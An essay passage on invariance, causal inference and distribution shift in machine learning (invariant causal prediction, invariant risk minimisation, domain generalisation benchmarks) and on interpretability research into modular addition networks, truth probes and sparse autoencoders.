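Like the asthma rule, the line depended on a policy that was not among its inputs. Lucas wanted economists to build their models from people's preferences and the available technology, which he thought would stay the same when policy changed. That is also an assumption about which relations are autonomous, and data from before a policy change cannot confirm it.

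### Woodward on causes and Nozick on objectivity

The philosopher James Woodward tied invariance to causation in *Making Things Happen* (2003). He defines an intervention on X as a change in X that can affect Y only through X, and he counts a generalisation as causal if it is invariant under at least some interventions. A falling barometer precedes storms in every town and season, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring on a storm, because low air pressure causes both the falling reading and the storm. This link is therefore invariant across many environments without being causal, and it remains useful for forecasting as long as nobody tampers with the needle.

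Woodward treats invariance as a matter of degree. For example, a spring pulls back in proportion to how far someone stretches it, but only up to a point. A claim that a relation is invariant is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the changes under which the relation holds.

In *Invariances* (2001), the American philosopher Robert Nozick explained objectivity as invariance under all admissible transformations, such as a change of observer. In special relativity, a one-metre rod that flies past at 60% of the speed of light measures only 0.8 metres, so its length depends on who measures it. All observers agree on the space-time interval, which combines the distance and the time between two events, so for Nozick the interval is objective. He thought that invariance also explains why people can reach an objective fact from different angles and agree on it, and why it doesn't depend on what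 they believe.

Realists can use invariance to improve on the argument from predictive success. A relation that holds in very different settings is harder to explain as a peculiarity of one of them.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the link between invariance and causation into a statistical method. It needs data from several environments and works as follows:

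1. Choose a set of inputs and fit a rule that predicts the outcome from them.
2. Test whether the same rule fits every environment, with errors that are distributed in the same way.
3. Repeat this for every possible set of inputs and keep the sets that pass.
4. Report only the inputs that belong to every set that passed.

If the inputs include all the direct causes of the outcome, and no environment changes how the outcome responds to them, the set of direct causes will pass with a probability the researcher chooses, such as 95%. When it passes, every reported input is a direct cause, because reported inputs belong to every set that passes.

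The method returns only the inputs that appear in every set that passes the test. If the environments are too alike, many different sets pass, and they may have no input in common, in which case the method returns nothing. It also has to test every possible set, and 20 inputs give more than a million sets. Photographs are a problem too, because no single pixel causes a picture to show a cow.

### Invariant risk minimisation

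Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a method that could learn its own variables from inputs such as pixels. They pointed out that developers usually shuffle data from different sources together, which destroys the evidence of how the sources differ. Suppose 80% of cows stand on green pasture in photographs from one country and 90% in photographs from another. The difference is a sign that the link between cows and grass is unstable, but a developer looking at the shuffled data would see only one strong correlation.

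The method splits a model into a function φ, which turns the input into a representation, and a function w, which turns the representation into a prediction. With Rᵉ for the average error in environment e, the goal is to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ φ) over φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other w′ gives a lower Rᵉ(w′ ∘ φ)

The constraint means that retraining w on any one environment, with the representation held fixed, would not reduce the error there. If the representation included the grass, the best w would give it more weight in the second country. If it included only the animal's shape, the same w could be best in both. A representation that ignored the input would also satisfy the constraint, so the method has to minimise the error as well.

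Their simplest example has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, and an outcome Y:

X₁ = noise of variance e²

Y = X₁ + noise of variance e²

X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

Here e² differs between environments. X₁ might be a patient's exposure to a virus, Y the severity of the illness, and X₂ a substance in the blood that rises with severity. Ordinary least squares, which minimises the average squared error, gives X₁ a weight of 1/(e² + 1) and X₂ a weight of e²/(e² + 1). Both weights are 0.5 when e² is 1, but 0.2 and 0.8 when e² is 4. A rule that uses only X₁ gives it a weight of 1 in every environment. This invariant rule is also the causal one, because X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂.

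The constraint is hard to enforce exactly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. For each environment, the program checks whether scaling all the model's predictions slightly up or down would reduce the error, and penalizes the model if it would. In the example, the rule with two weights of 0.5 incurs no penalty where e² is 1. Where e² is 4, its error would fall if all its predictions were 14% larger, so it is penalized. The causal rule incurs no penalty in any environment.

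They also tested the method on images of handwritten digits, which the model had to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. They changed a quarter of the labels at random, so shape alone could predict at most 75% of them. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour agreed with the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test. Ordinary training produced a model that relied mainly on colour and did worse than chance on the test. The new method was less accurate in training but more accurate on the test.

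Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for certain linear models, a rule that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across new ones, provided the training environments differ enough and their number grows with the number of variables. They could not prove the same for nonlinear models such as neural networks, though two environments were often enough in their experiments.

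"Invariant Risk Minimization" takes an openly realist view of what invariance shows. It says that if Newton's apple and the planets obey the same equations, "chances are that gravitation is a ...".

### What the causal rule costs

Arjovsky and colleagues recommend the causal rule in the example for its worst-case behaviour. If something fixed X₂ at a million, any rule that used X₂ would fail badly. Most shifts are milder, and simple arithmetic on the three equations shows how the two rules compare under them. This comparison is not from their paper.

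Where e² is 1, least squares learns a rule with both weights at 0.5. In any environment, that rule's error on each case is half the noise in Y minus half the noise in X₂, so its average squared error is 0.25(e² + 1), compared with e² for the causal rule.

| Change after training at e² = 1 | Error using both inputs | Error of the causal rule |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.5 | 1 |
| e² rises to 4 | 1.25 | 4 |
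| e² falls to 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| e² falls to 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.1 |
| X₂ reverses its sign | 3.5 | 1 |
| X₂ sticks at 1,000,000 | About 250 billion | 1 |

When only e² changes, the causal rule predicts better only if e² falls below 1/3. Training in a noisier environment raises this threshold, but never above 1. Although X₂ varies with the environment, it is still worth using in most of these environments because it carries information about Y that X₁ lacks.

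If X₂ reverses its sign, the causal rule has an error of 1, compared with 3.5 for the rule that uses both inputs. The causal rule therefore protects against unforeseen changes but is less accurate under mild ones. If a reversal were the only possible change, using both inputs would give a lower average error as long as the chance of a reversal was below one in six. However, people seldom know this probability, and a user who cannot tolerate even one large failure may want the causal rule even if a reversal is unlikely.

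### Does robustness require a causal model?

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent with low regret under a large set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever produces the data. An agent here is any system that chooses a decision from what it observes, and its regret is how far its average result falls short of the best possible. If the regret is zero, the model is exact.

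The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as setting it to a fixed value or adding 2 to it. The theorem also covers mixtures, in which each intervention happens with a stated probability. In the proof, the agent receives descriptions of a series of mixtures, and the causal model is derived from the points where the agent's best decision changes.

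Suppose an agent bets on whether a random patient in a ward has a fever. It learns that someone has infected the whole ward with a virus, and that a share p of the patients, picked at random, then took a drug that always removes fever. If the virus causes a fever with probability q, a random patient has a fever with probability (1 − p)·q, and the agent should change its bet when this falls to one half. If it changes its bet at p = 37.5%, then q must be 0.5/0.625, or 80%.

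In another ward nobody has the virus, and a share p took a drug that always causes fever. If the agent changes its bet at p = 44.4%, the chance of a fever without the virus or the drug must be 10%. We can infer from the agent's bets alone that infection raises the risk from 10% to 80%.

The theorem depends on several assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its success. A weather forecaster meets this condition, but a model that decides whom to admit to hospital does not, because its decisions change who survives. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this assumption. At least one shift must also change which decision is best, because otherwise the agent could ignore its surroundings. Finally, the theorem fails for a few finely balanced problems in which a variable has no effect on the average result.

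The most demanding assumption is that the agent performs well under all mixtures of local interventions on every relevant variable, including variables it cannot observe. No trained model has been shown to do this. Richens and Everitt expect that agents that handle fewer shifts still need some causal knowledge, but less. If regret is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be impossible to recover.

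The theorem explains why more data of the same kind may not make a model robust. Records of X and Y from one distribution usually cannot show whether X causes Y or Y causes X. An agent that adapts to interventions on either must have got the causal direction from another source, such as other environments or built-in assumptions.

"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" supports realism less than its title suggests. Richens and Everitt prove that the agent's decisions, taken together, contain the same information as a causal model, but not that the agent stores this information as a graph or in any form that a researcher could find inside it. An instrumentalist could accept the theorem and say that the agent is a very good tool for a very wide range of conditions. But the tool's decisions would still encode the right answer to every question about what causes what among the relevant variables,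 so realists and instrumentalists would have little left to disagree about.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result in which the agent's goals vary instead of its environment. An agent that can reliably reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model that predicts the results of its actions. An agent that looks only one step ahead need not learn such a model, even if it is optimal. Likewise, the taxi networks that found shortest routes but failed after a detour had been doing a task that did not require a full map.

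### Tests on image collections

In practice, training for invariance has seldom beaten ordinary training. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both helped to develop invariant risk minimisation, compared methods for generalising to new environments on seven datasets, each with several environments. They found that ordinary training on the pooled data, when done carefully, performed as well as the best published methods.

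*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports that, across five image collections from the same set, accuracy in unseen environments averaged 63.3% for ordinary training and 61.6% for invariant risk minimisation. Most of the gap came from DomainNet, where the invariant method was 7 points behind. On the other four collections, ordinary training averaged 68.9% and the invariant method 68.5%, with the invariant method slightly ahead on two of them.

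Part of the problem is choosing between trained models. A developer has to decide how heavily to penalise rules that vary across environments, with no data from the new environment to guide her. If she picks the model that does best on held-out data from the training environments, she will tend to pick one that relies on grass. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to make this choice.

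A model can have a penalty near zero and still fail to follow the invariant rule in new environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) constructs a model that follows the invariant rule on nearly all the training data and the rule from ordinary training on all other inputs. Like "grue", it matches the right rule on nearly all observed cases and departs from it elsewhere. The penalty is almost zero because the exceptions are rare in training. In an environment far from the training ones, however, nearly every input is an exception, and the model does no better there than one trained in the ordinary way.

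These results count against particular methods. They leave open whether a model would do better if someone simply told it which inputs were causes.

### Causal inputs on real tasks

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested this on 16 tasks with tabular data, such as predicting income, diabetes or death in hospital. Each task had a natural distribution shift, for example between groups of people. Using published research and expert advice, they chose a set of inputs that almost certainly influence the outcome and a wider set that arguably do. For diabetes, the narrow set contained sex, education, marital status and former smoking. The wider set added inputs such as obesity, which can both cause diabetes and result from its treatment. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results and another 468,000 to check robustness.

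Models that used every available input had the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, both in distribution and out of distribution, within the margin of error. Models that used the wider set of causes came next, and those that used the narrow set came last. Using only causes did not reduce the drop in accuracy between environments. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller for models that used all the inputs.

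Five tasks also had inputs that can be effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure when the outcome is diabetes. Adding these to the causal inputs improved accuracy in the new environment in all five, just as X₂ usually helps in the regression example. Invariant risk minimisation and similar methods did no better than ordinary models that used the wider causal set. Nastl and Hardt also ran invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it found causes in only one.

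The narrow sets were often very small. The set for predicting death in hospital contained only five of 7,491 inputs, and in seven tasks the resulting models often did little more than predict the more common outcome every time. The comparison therefore partly measures how much information each model had. This is less of a problem for the wider set, which included 36 of 54 inputs for voting and 42 of 46 for readmission to hospital. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of the inputs for each task. Only a few, all in one task, clearly beat the full set.

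The theory guarantees the best worst-case performance only if the inputs include all the direct causes of the outcome and the way the outcome depends on them stays fixed. Nastl and Hardt argue that real tabular datasets seldom meet these conditions, and they do not claim to have refuted the theory. They also suggest why using all the inputs worked so well: if environments differ only in how common each kind of case is, the best possible rule is the same in all of them. They think causal methods may help in predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital, because the change in treatment there reverses a relation that the model would otherwise use.

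### When causes vary and correlations stay

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the test had not compared stable causes with unstable correlations. They re-examined three of the tasks where causal inputs had done worst. Many of the inputs labelled as causes, including place of birth and race in the income task, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most. That relation hardly changed for many of the other inputs. In their view, either the labels were wrong or unmeasured factors affected both the inputs and the outcome.

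They also simulated an outcome that depended on one input labelled causal and several labelled non-causal. The model that used only the causal input performed better when the effect of the non-causal inputs reversed after training, while the model that used all the inputs performed better when nothing changed. This matches the worked example, but it is weak evidence for preferring causal inputs in particular, because the outcome responds to both kinds of input in the same way in the simulation's equation, and the researchers chose which kind would change. The simulation shows that a model should avoid inputs whose effects will reverse, whether or not they are causal.

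The reply explains the result but gives developers little to act on. Machlanski and colleagues identified the stable inputs using data from both sides of the shift, which a developer does not have beforehand. If every unstable cause is judged to have been an incomplete one, no evidence can count against the claim that causes are stable, and a hospital can't use that claim to decide which inputs to trust next year.

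A relation can be causal and still hold in only a few places. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller school classes, which improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California, where schools had to hire many inexperienced teachers to staff the extra classes. Class size mattered in both states, but so did the supply of good teachers, and a model with only class size as an input would not have predicted the difference. The barometer is the opposite case, since its readings predict the weather almost everywhere without causing it. Causal knowledge is most useful when it explains which changes would break a relation, and a list of causes alone does not do that.

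### Truth as invariance

Lopez-Paz accepts that the evidence for invariant risk minimisation was limited, but he defends the idea behind it and extends it to language models. These models learn to give high probability to text like their training data, but in his view probability is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Someone wins the lottery every week, although each win is improbable. If a model's training data repeated often enough that the capital of France is Berlin, the model would give that false statement a high probability.

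Lopez-Paz points out that people who hear something surprising check whether the radio, their friends and an encyclopedia all agree. He concludes that people should judge a statement by whether it is invariant across relevant changes in the environment. He draws on Nozick and Woodward, and on the structural realists, who trust relations that survive a change of theory.

Lopez-Paz sketches how a language model could test its answers for invariance. The model would list perspectives that might change the answer to a question, answer from each one, and keep only what the answers share. Given a patient's symptoms, it might answer as a rheumatologist and as specialists in blood diseases and hormones. If the answers had nothing in common, it should decline to answer. Lopez-Paz thinks this may work where earlier methods struggled, because a written explanation can reveal a shortcut that can't be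 seen from a label alone. For example, an explanation that mentions water in the background reveals that the model did not identify a waterbird from the bird itself. This helps only if the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. He reports no experiment on the procedure.

Agreement of this kind can also reflect a shared mistake, as with networks trained on the same slides. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that one model's perspectives all come from the same training data, and that exposing a shared error requires other models, outside sources or experiments. He also considers the objection that a large enough model would see every correlation in every environment and would need no principle of invariance. He replies that the world keeps producing new environments.

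### Who chooses the changes?

Every regularity is invariant under some changes and fails under others, so a claim of invariance depends on which changes count. In the regression example, the causal rule is safe in every environment that Arjovsky and colleagues call valid because their definition excludes any change in how Y responds on average to its causes. Suppose a rise in X₁ began to lower Y by as much as it used to raise it. At e² = 1, the causal rule's error would be 5, while the rule that used both inputs would have an error of 1.5, because X₂ would still follow Y. These figures again come from arithmetic on the equations.

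Dividing the data into environments also requires judgement. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so every regularity passes the invariance test. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can create false correlations or destroy the invariance the researcher is looking for. Federica Russo, a philosopher of science whom Lopez-Paz quotes, wrote in 2014 that social scientists have no "golden recipe" for choosing environments.

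Nozick accepted that nobody can list the admissible transformations in advance. He thought scientists discover them together with the facts. A new fact shows that some transformation matters, and the revised list leads scientists to look for new facts. Physicists who had found Newton's laws invariant across every place and season had no reason to test whether the laws also held at different speeds until electrodynamics gave them one. This plausibly describes how science corrects itself over decades, but it offers little help in deciding this month whether to use a model at a new hospital.

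One need not be a realist to choose which changes a regularity should survive. Van Fraassen, who believes only what theories imply about observable things, made symmetry central to his account of science in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). He observed that identifying the relevant features of a problem amounts to deciding which transformations leave it essentially the same. For a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia, someone has to decide whether a hospital's admission policy is a relevant feature. The original records came from 78 hospitals, and the asthma rule might well have been invariant across all of them if they all routinely sent these patients to intensive care. Only records from somewhere without that practice could have shown that the rule depended on it.

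## Regularities that interpretability finds inside models

Doctors could question the asthma rule because they could read it. Interpretability researchers try to make neural networks readable too. They study a network's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, to find out which regularities the network uses. A user who knew these regularities could anticipate which changes in the data would cause errors.

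Interpretability researchers also find regularities. Suppose someone gives a language model 1,000 sentences and finds a weighted sum of its activations, which researchers call a direction, that is high for true sentences and low for false ones. The claim "this direction encodes truth" extends the pattern in those 1,000 sentences to all others, and it may fail for sentences of another kind. The question of realism therefore arises again about the model's insides. Anyone who has the model can read its activations exactly, whereas nobody could see the ether. But as with Goodman's emeralds, it is uncertain which patterns will continue.

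### A network that adds on a circle

Realists can point to a small network that researchers have almost completely reverse-engineered. It does modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Clocks do this with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

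By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to add angles. For inputs a and b and each candidate answer c, it works as follows, with w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, called a frequency:

1. Place a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb, and store the cosine and sine of each angle.
2. Combine them into the cosine and sine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb.
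3. Give each c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is 1 for the right answer.
4. Repeat this for several frequencies, add up the scores and choose the c with the highest total.

A single frequency would barely distinguish the right answer from some wrong ones. At k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the one off by 8 scores only about 1.4.

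Several kinds of evidence supported this account. The weights and activations rose and fell in regular waves, and five cosines of the predicted form accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved performance. The account also helped to explain grokking. The part of the network that adds angles had been growing steadily before accuracy jumped, and the jump came as training removed what the network had memorised. A realist can count this in the account's favour, since the account helped to explain the course of training as well as the finished network's answers.

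This case is unusual because researchers can compare the explanation with the network on every possible input. A shift in how often each input pair appears therefore can't introduce inputs they were unable to check. Models that process English text or photographs have far too many possible inputs to check them all.

### A second algorithm for the same task

Even after a check of every input, researchers could still disagree about how such networks add. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Some seemed to use the method just described, which the paper calls the Clock. Others used the Pizza, which averages the positions of the two points instead of adding their angles.

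A clock face shows how the Pizza works. The pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4 modulo 12, and the midpoint of each pair lies on the line through 2 and 8. The network can therefore find the sum from the line the midpoint is on. This fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because pairs with different sums, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, all have the centre as their midpoint. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that pairs far apart on one circle are closer together on another.

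The two methods give a candidate answer these scores:

Clock: cos w(a + b − c)

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

Zhong and colleagues compared both formulas with the outputs of a Pizza network restricted to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance, and the Clock formula about 75%. The Clock formula describes the wrong method for this network, but it could have looked fairly successful if nobody had thought of the Pizza formula, which makes this a very small example of Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives.

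Small changes in a network's width or in its attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input, could determine which method it learned. Like the image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, these networks gave the same answers on ordinary tests but worked differently inside. The difference showed when the researchers left only one circle in a network. The Pizza network was then right on only 32.8% of pairs and failed completely when the two numbers were certain distances apart, while a Clock network restricted in the same way did not depend on that distance. Anyone compressing such a network would need to know which method it used.

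McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both methods carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, much as two programs can carry out the same search while storing their data differently. The algorithm narrows down the answer with several partial clues. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime number such as 59 cannot be split into smaller factors as 91 can, but the networks do something similar with groups of numbers that lie close together on one of their circles.

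Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and claim that the Clock does not occur naturally. They prove that if each neuron in the first layer adds one wave that depends on a to another that depends on b, then under certain conditions the layer's inputs form either the Pizza's disc or a doughnut shape, but never the Clock's circle. They examined hundreds of networks and found that the conditions held. They also found the Pizza's disc in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published.

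If they are right, the account from 2023 was partly wrong about how the network combines its inputs, even though it had passed every test its authors set. The circles, the frequencies and the dependence on a + b − c all remain, much as Fresnel's equations remained after physicists abandoned the ether. A structural realist could count this as support. But the proof concerns the first layer, and Zhong and colleagues had found differences in how the outputs of the two kinds of network responded to changes in their inputs. Whether the networks use "the same algorithm" depends partly on how detailed the description is.

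Whether researchers see structure in a network also depends on the variables they use. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed much messier than those that add, because they appeared to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the mess came from analysing them with a mathematical tool suited to addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so one can multiply 2 (3²) by 6 (3³) by adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers ordered the numbers by their exponents, the network used only a few frequencies and turned out to be adding the exponents. The apparent mess was an artefact in Buckner's sense, produced by the tool. A network that looks messy may therefore have a simple structure that nobody has found the right variables to describe.

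### Simplified models under distribution shift

Researchers cannot describe every number in a larger network, so they usually simplify it first, for example by keeping only the few directions along which its activations vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such simplified models still behave like the originals when the data change.

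Researchers trained small transformers to predict the next closing bracket in strings with 20 types of brackets, nested up to ten deep. For example, the right answer after "( [ ]" is ")". The transformers seemed to compute how deeply nested each position was and then look back for the latest unmatched bracket at that depth. The researchers simplified the numbers that the second layer uses to look back, then compared the simplified networks' predictions with those of the originals.

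With only four dimensions kept, the simplified version agreed with the original network almost 100% of the time on strings with familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. The simplification had kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer detail that the network needed for harder strings. Someone who studied only the simplified version would therefore have underestimated how well the network handles unfamiliar arrangements.

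A different simplification had the opposite effect. The researchers made the second layer attend only to the bracket it scored highest, whereas the original also gave some attention to others. This version matched the original on every test except strings nested more deeply than any in training, where it did slightly better. A simplification could therefore match the original under one distribution shift but not another.

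The researchers found a similar gap in networks trained to complete Java code. One part of a network seemed to copy words from earlier in the code. When they simplified that part, the network still made the same prediction in 75% of the cases where the original had correctly completed a repeated word. In programming languages the network had not trained on, the figure fell as low as 61%. They found no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

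One likely cause is that a feature can matter a great deal and still account for little of the variation in a network's activations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this with a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers reduced the activations to two dimensions, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard one unless they kept at least four. If the easy feature is enough for most training data, an explanation based on two dimensions will look complete until the data change.

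Friedman and colleagues suggest that including shifted data when fitting the simplification might close some of the gaps, but that helps only if such data is already available. They studied small networks and simplified one part at a time, so we can infer little about large language models from the size of these gaps. Their experiments still show that an explanation can work on a narrower range of inputs than the model it explains.

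### Truth probes and the word "not"

The direction that seems to encode truth has run into a similar problem. Researchers find such directions by training probes on a model's activations for sentences labelled true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2024 that probes from earlier work failed on negated sentences. Four sentences show how this can happen:

| Sentence | Is it true? | Do the city and country belong together? |
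|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No |

A direction that tracks whether the city and country belong together will look exactly like one that tracks truth if a researcher uses only sentences like the first two, but it will be wrong on every sentence like the last two.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer language model from 2024, to tell true from false using plain statements about cities. By layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, which means they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. A probe that had learned nothing would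 have scored 0.5, so these probes had learned something systematic other than truth. Probes from the middle layers worked well on both kinds of statement.

Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the model uses two directions, one for truth in general and one that reverses when a sentence contains "not". Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the activations' truth-related variation each direction explained. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the reversing one. The two-direction account therefore seems to describe a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed arrangement.

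*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions Levinstein and Herrmann's finding by proposing that success on negated sentences depends more on the language model than on the probe. It compares models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. According to Poulis and colleagues, the study found that truth directions carried over well to simple logical variations but less well to difficult general-knowledge questions. Both explanations could be right, since a more capable model might also separate truth from mere association more clearly.

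A realist can say that the middle layers contain a real representation of truth and that earlier researchers looked for it in layers that were too early. Passing the negation test is good evidence for this view, because a direction that tracked only association would have failed. But Poulis and colleagues also found that probes became much less reliable when judging a sentence took several steps, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five. Asking the model to judge whether a sentence was correct also changed the directions they found. The middle-layer direction may therefore represent something narrower than truth, such as agreement with facts the model can easily recall. Poulis and colleagues tested only four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about today's much larger models.

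### Sparse autoencoder features

A probe can find only the concepts its labels mark, so researchers have also used sparse autoencoders, which need no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few for each input. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, will correspond to one concept. A feature that did might keep working on shifted data, where a probe may fail because it learned accidental patterns in its training examples.

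Two comparisons in 2025 gave little support to this hope. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in messages to a language model. A classifier that used about 20 autoencoder features did well on messages like those it had trained on but distinctly worse on shifted data, where an ordinary linear probe remained nearly perfect. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, compared the two approaches on 113 datasets under several difficult conditions, including mislabelled examples and covariate shift. Autoencoder features sometimes did better on a particular dataset but had no consistent advantage.

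In the first comparison, the ordinary probe found usable information about harmful intent in the language model, but the selected autoencoder features captured only some of it. A feature with a clear label, such as "harmful request", may therefore cover fewer cases than the label suggests. Something similar happened to the simplified bracket networks, though the cause may have been different.

### When does a network represent something?

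Philosophers have tried to say what more is needed before an internal pattern counts as a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient. An internal state represents some feature of a system's surroundings or inputs if:

- it carries information about that feature
- the system can use that information
- using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature
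- the state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour.

Yetman compares this to a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets and about the ink at the factory that printed it. Someone who finds her way with the map uses only the information about the streets, so for her the map represents the streets and not the ink.

A successful probe establishes only the first condition. To establish the others, researchers have to intervene, as they did when they edited Othello-GPT's internal board. Behaviour also has to be robust, which for Yetman means it would withstand small changes in circumstances, including ones that never occur. Evidence from a single distribution is therefore not enough to show that a model represents something in this sense.

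Even the first condition depends on the data. Yetman measures information by how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. A direction that tracks whether a city and country belong together carries one bit of information about truth, the maximum, when the sentences are plain statements, half of them true and half false. In the same model, it carries none when all four kinds of sentence in the table are equally common, because half the sentences in which the city and country belong together are then false. A researcher who says that a direction carries information about truth should therefore specify which sentences the claim covers.

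Yetman argues that language models have representations, but he leaves open whether they represent the world or only features of text. The existence of these representations does not settle whether a model is right about the world. Someone could accept that a model contains a representation of "Paris is in France" and still not treat it as evidence about Paris.

### From the model to the world

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, explain what scientists can learn about a phenomenon from a trained model of it. Each part of a traditional scientific model stands for something. In Newton's law of gravity, for example, m stands for a mass and r for a distance. The weights of a neural network usually don't stand for anything, so Freiesleben and colleagues argue that scientists should treat only the whole network as a representation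 of the phenomenon.

Their example is a researcher who wants to know how pupils' marks in Portuguese relate to their marks in mathematics, both out of 20. She first fits a straight line:

mathematics mark = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese mark − average Portuguese mark)

The 0.77 is the rise in the expected mathematics mark that goes with one extra mark in Portuguese. She then trains a neural network on everything known about the pupils. This reduces the average squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but no single weight in the network gives the answer to her question. She can instead average the network's predictions over realistic pupils with each Portuguese mark. The result is fairly certain for marks between 8 and 17 but much less certain outside that range, where she has few pupils.

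The method works because training with common measures of error leads a model towards some property of P(Y|X). Minimising squared error, for example, leads it towards the average of Y for each input X. Freiesleben and colleagues infer that interpretation can answer a scientific question only if a perfect predictor, together with further knowledge of how the data are distributed, would be enough to answer it. Ordinary supervised training gives no direct access to the causes that produced the data. The network can show that pupils who are good at Portuguese tend to be good at mathematics, but not whether tutoring them in Portuguese would raise their mathematics marks.

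Similarly, a flawless interpretation of a network trained on the pneumonia records could have shown doctors that the network used the asthma rule, but they would have had to work out for themselves why to distrust the rule.

Freiesleben and colleagues separate scientific inference from auditing. A scientist learning from a model should give it only realistic inputs. An auditor checks the model against what she already knows, and may also want to see how it handles input combinations that never occur. This distinction blurs under distribution shift, since an unrealistic combination can become common after a change of policy. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against trusting a model's extrapolations unless its learning algorithm had a strong inductive bias suited to the subject.

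Their argument is convincing about models trained to predict an outcome from ordinary records, but less convincing when they call the analysis of single parts of a network "hopeless". They cite a unit in an image classifier that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees, and studies in which changing such units did not have the expected effect. But removing five frequencies from the modular addition network had the effect that Nanda and colleagues expected. Some parts of some networks therefore have a clear role, though scientists cannot assume this in advance.

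### Should researchers aim for usefulness or full understanding?

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Neel Nanda, who had led the modular addition study, heads the team. The team now starts from specific safety problems and judges its methods by their results on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. It also tries simple methods first. If an ordinary probe detects harmful requests, for example, the team sees no need for a more complex method.

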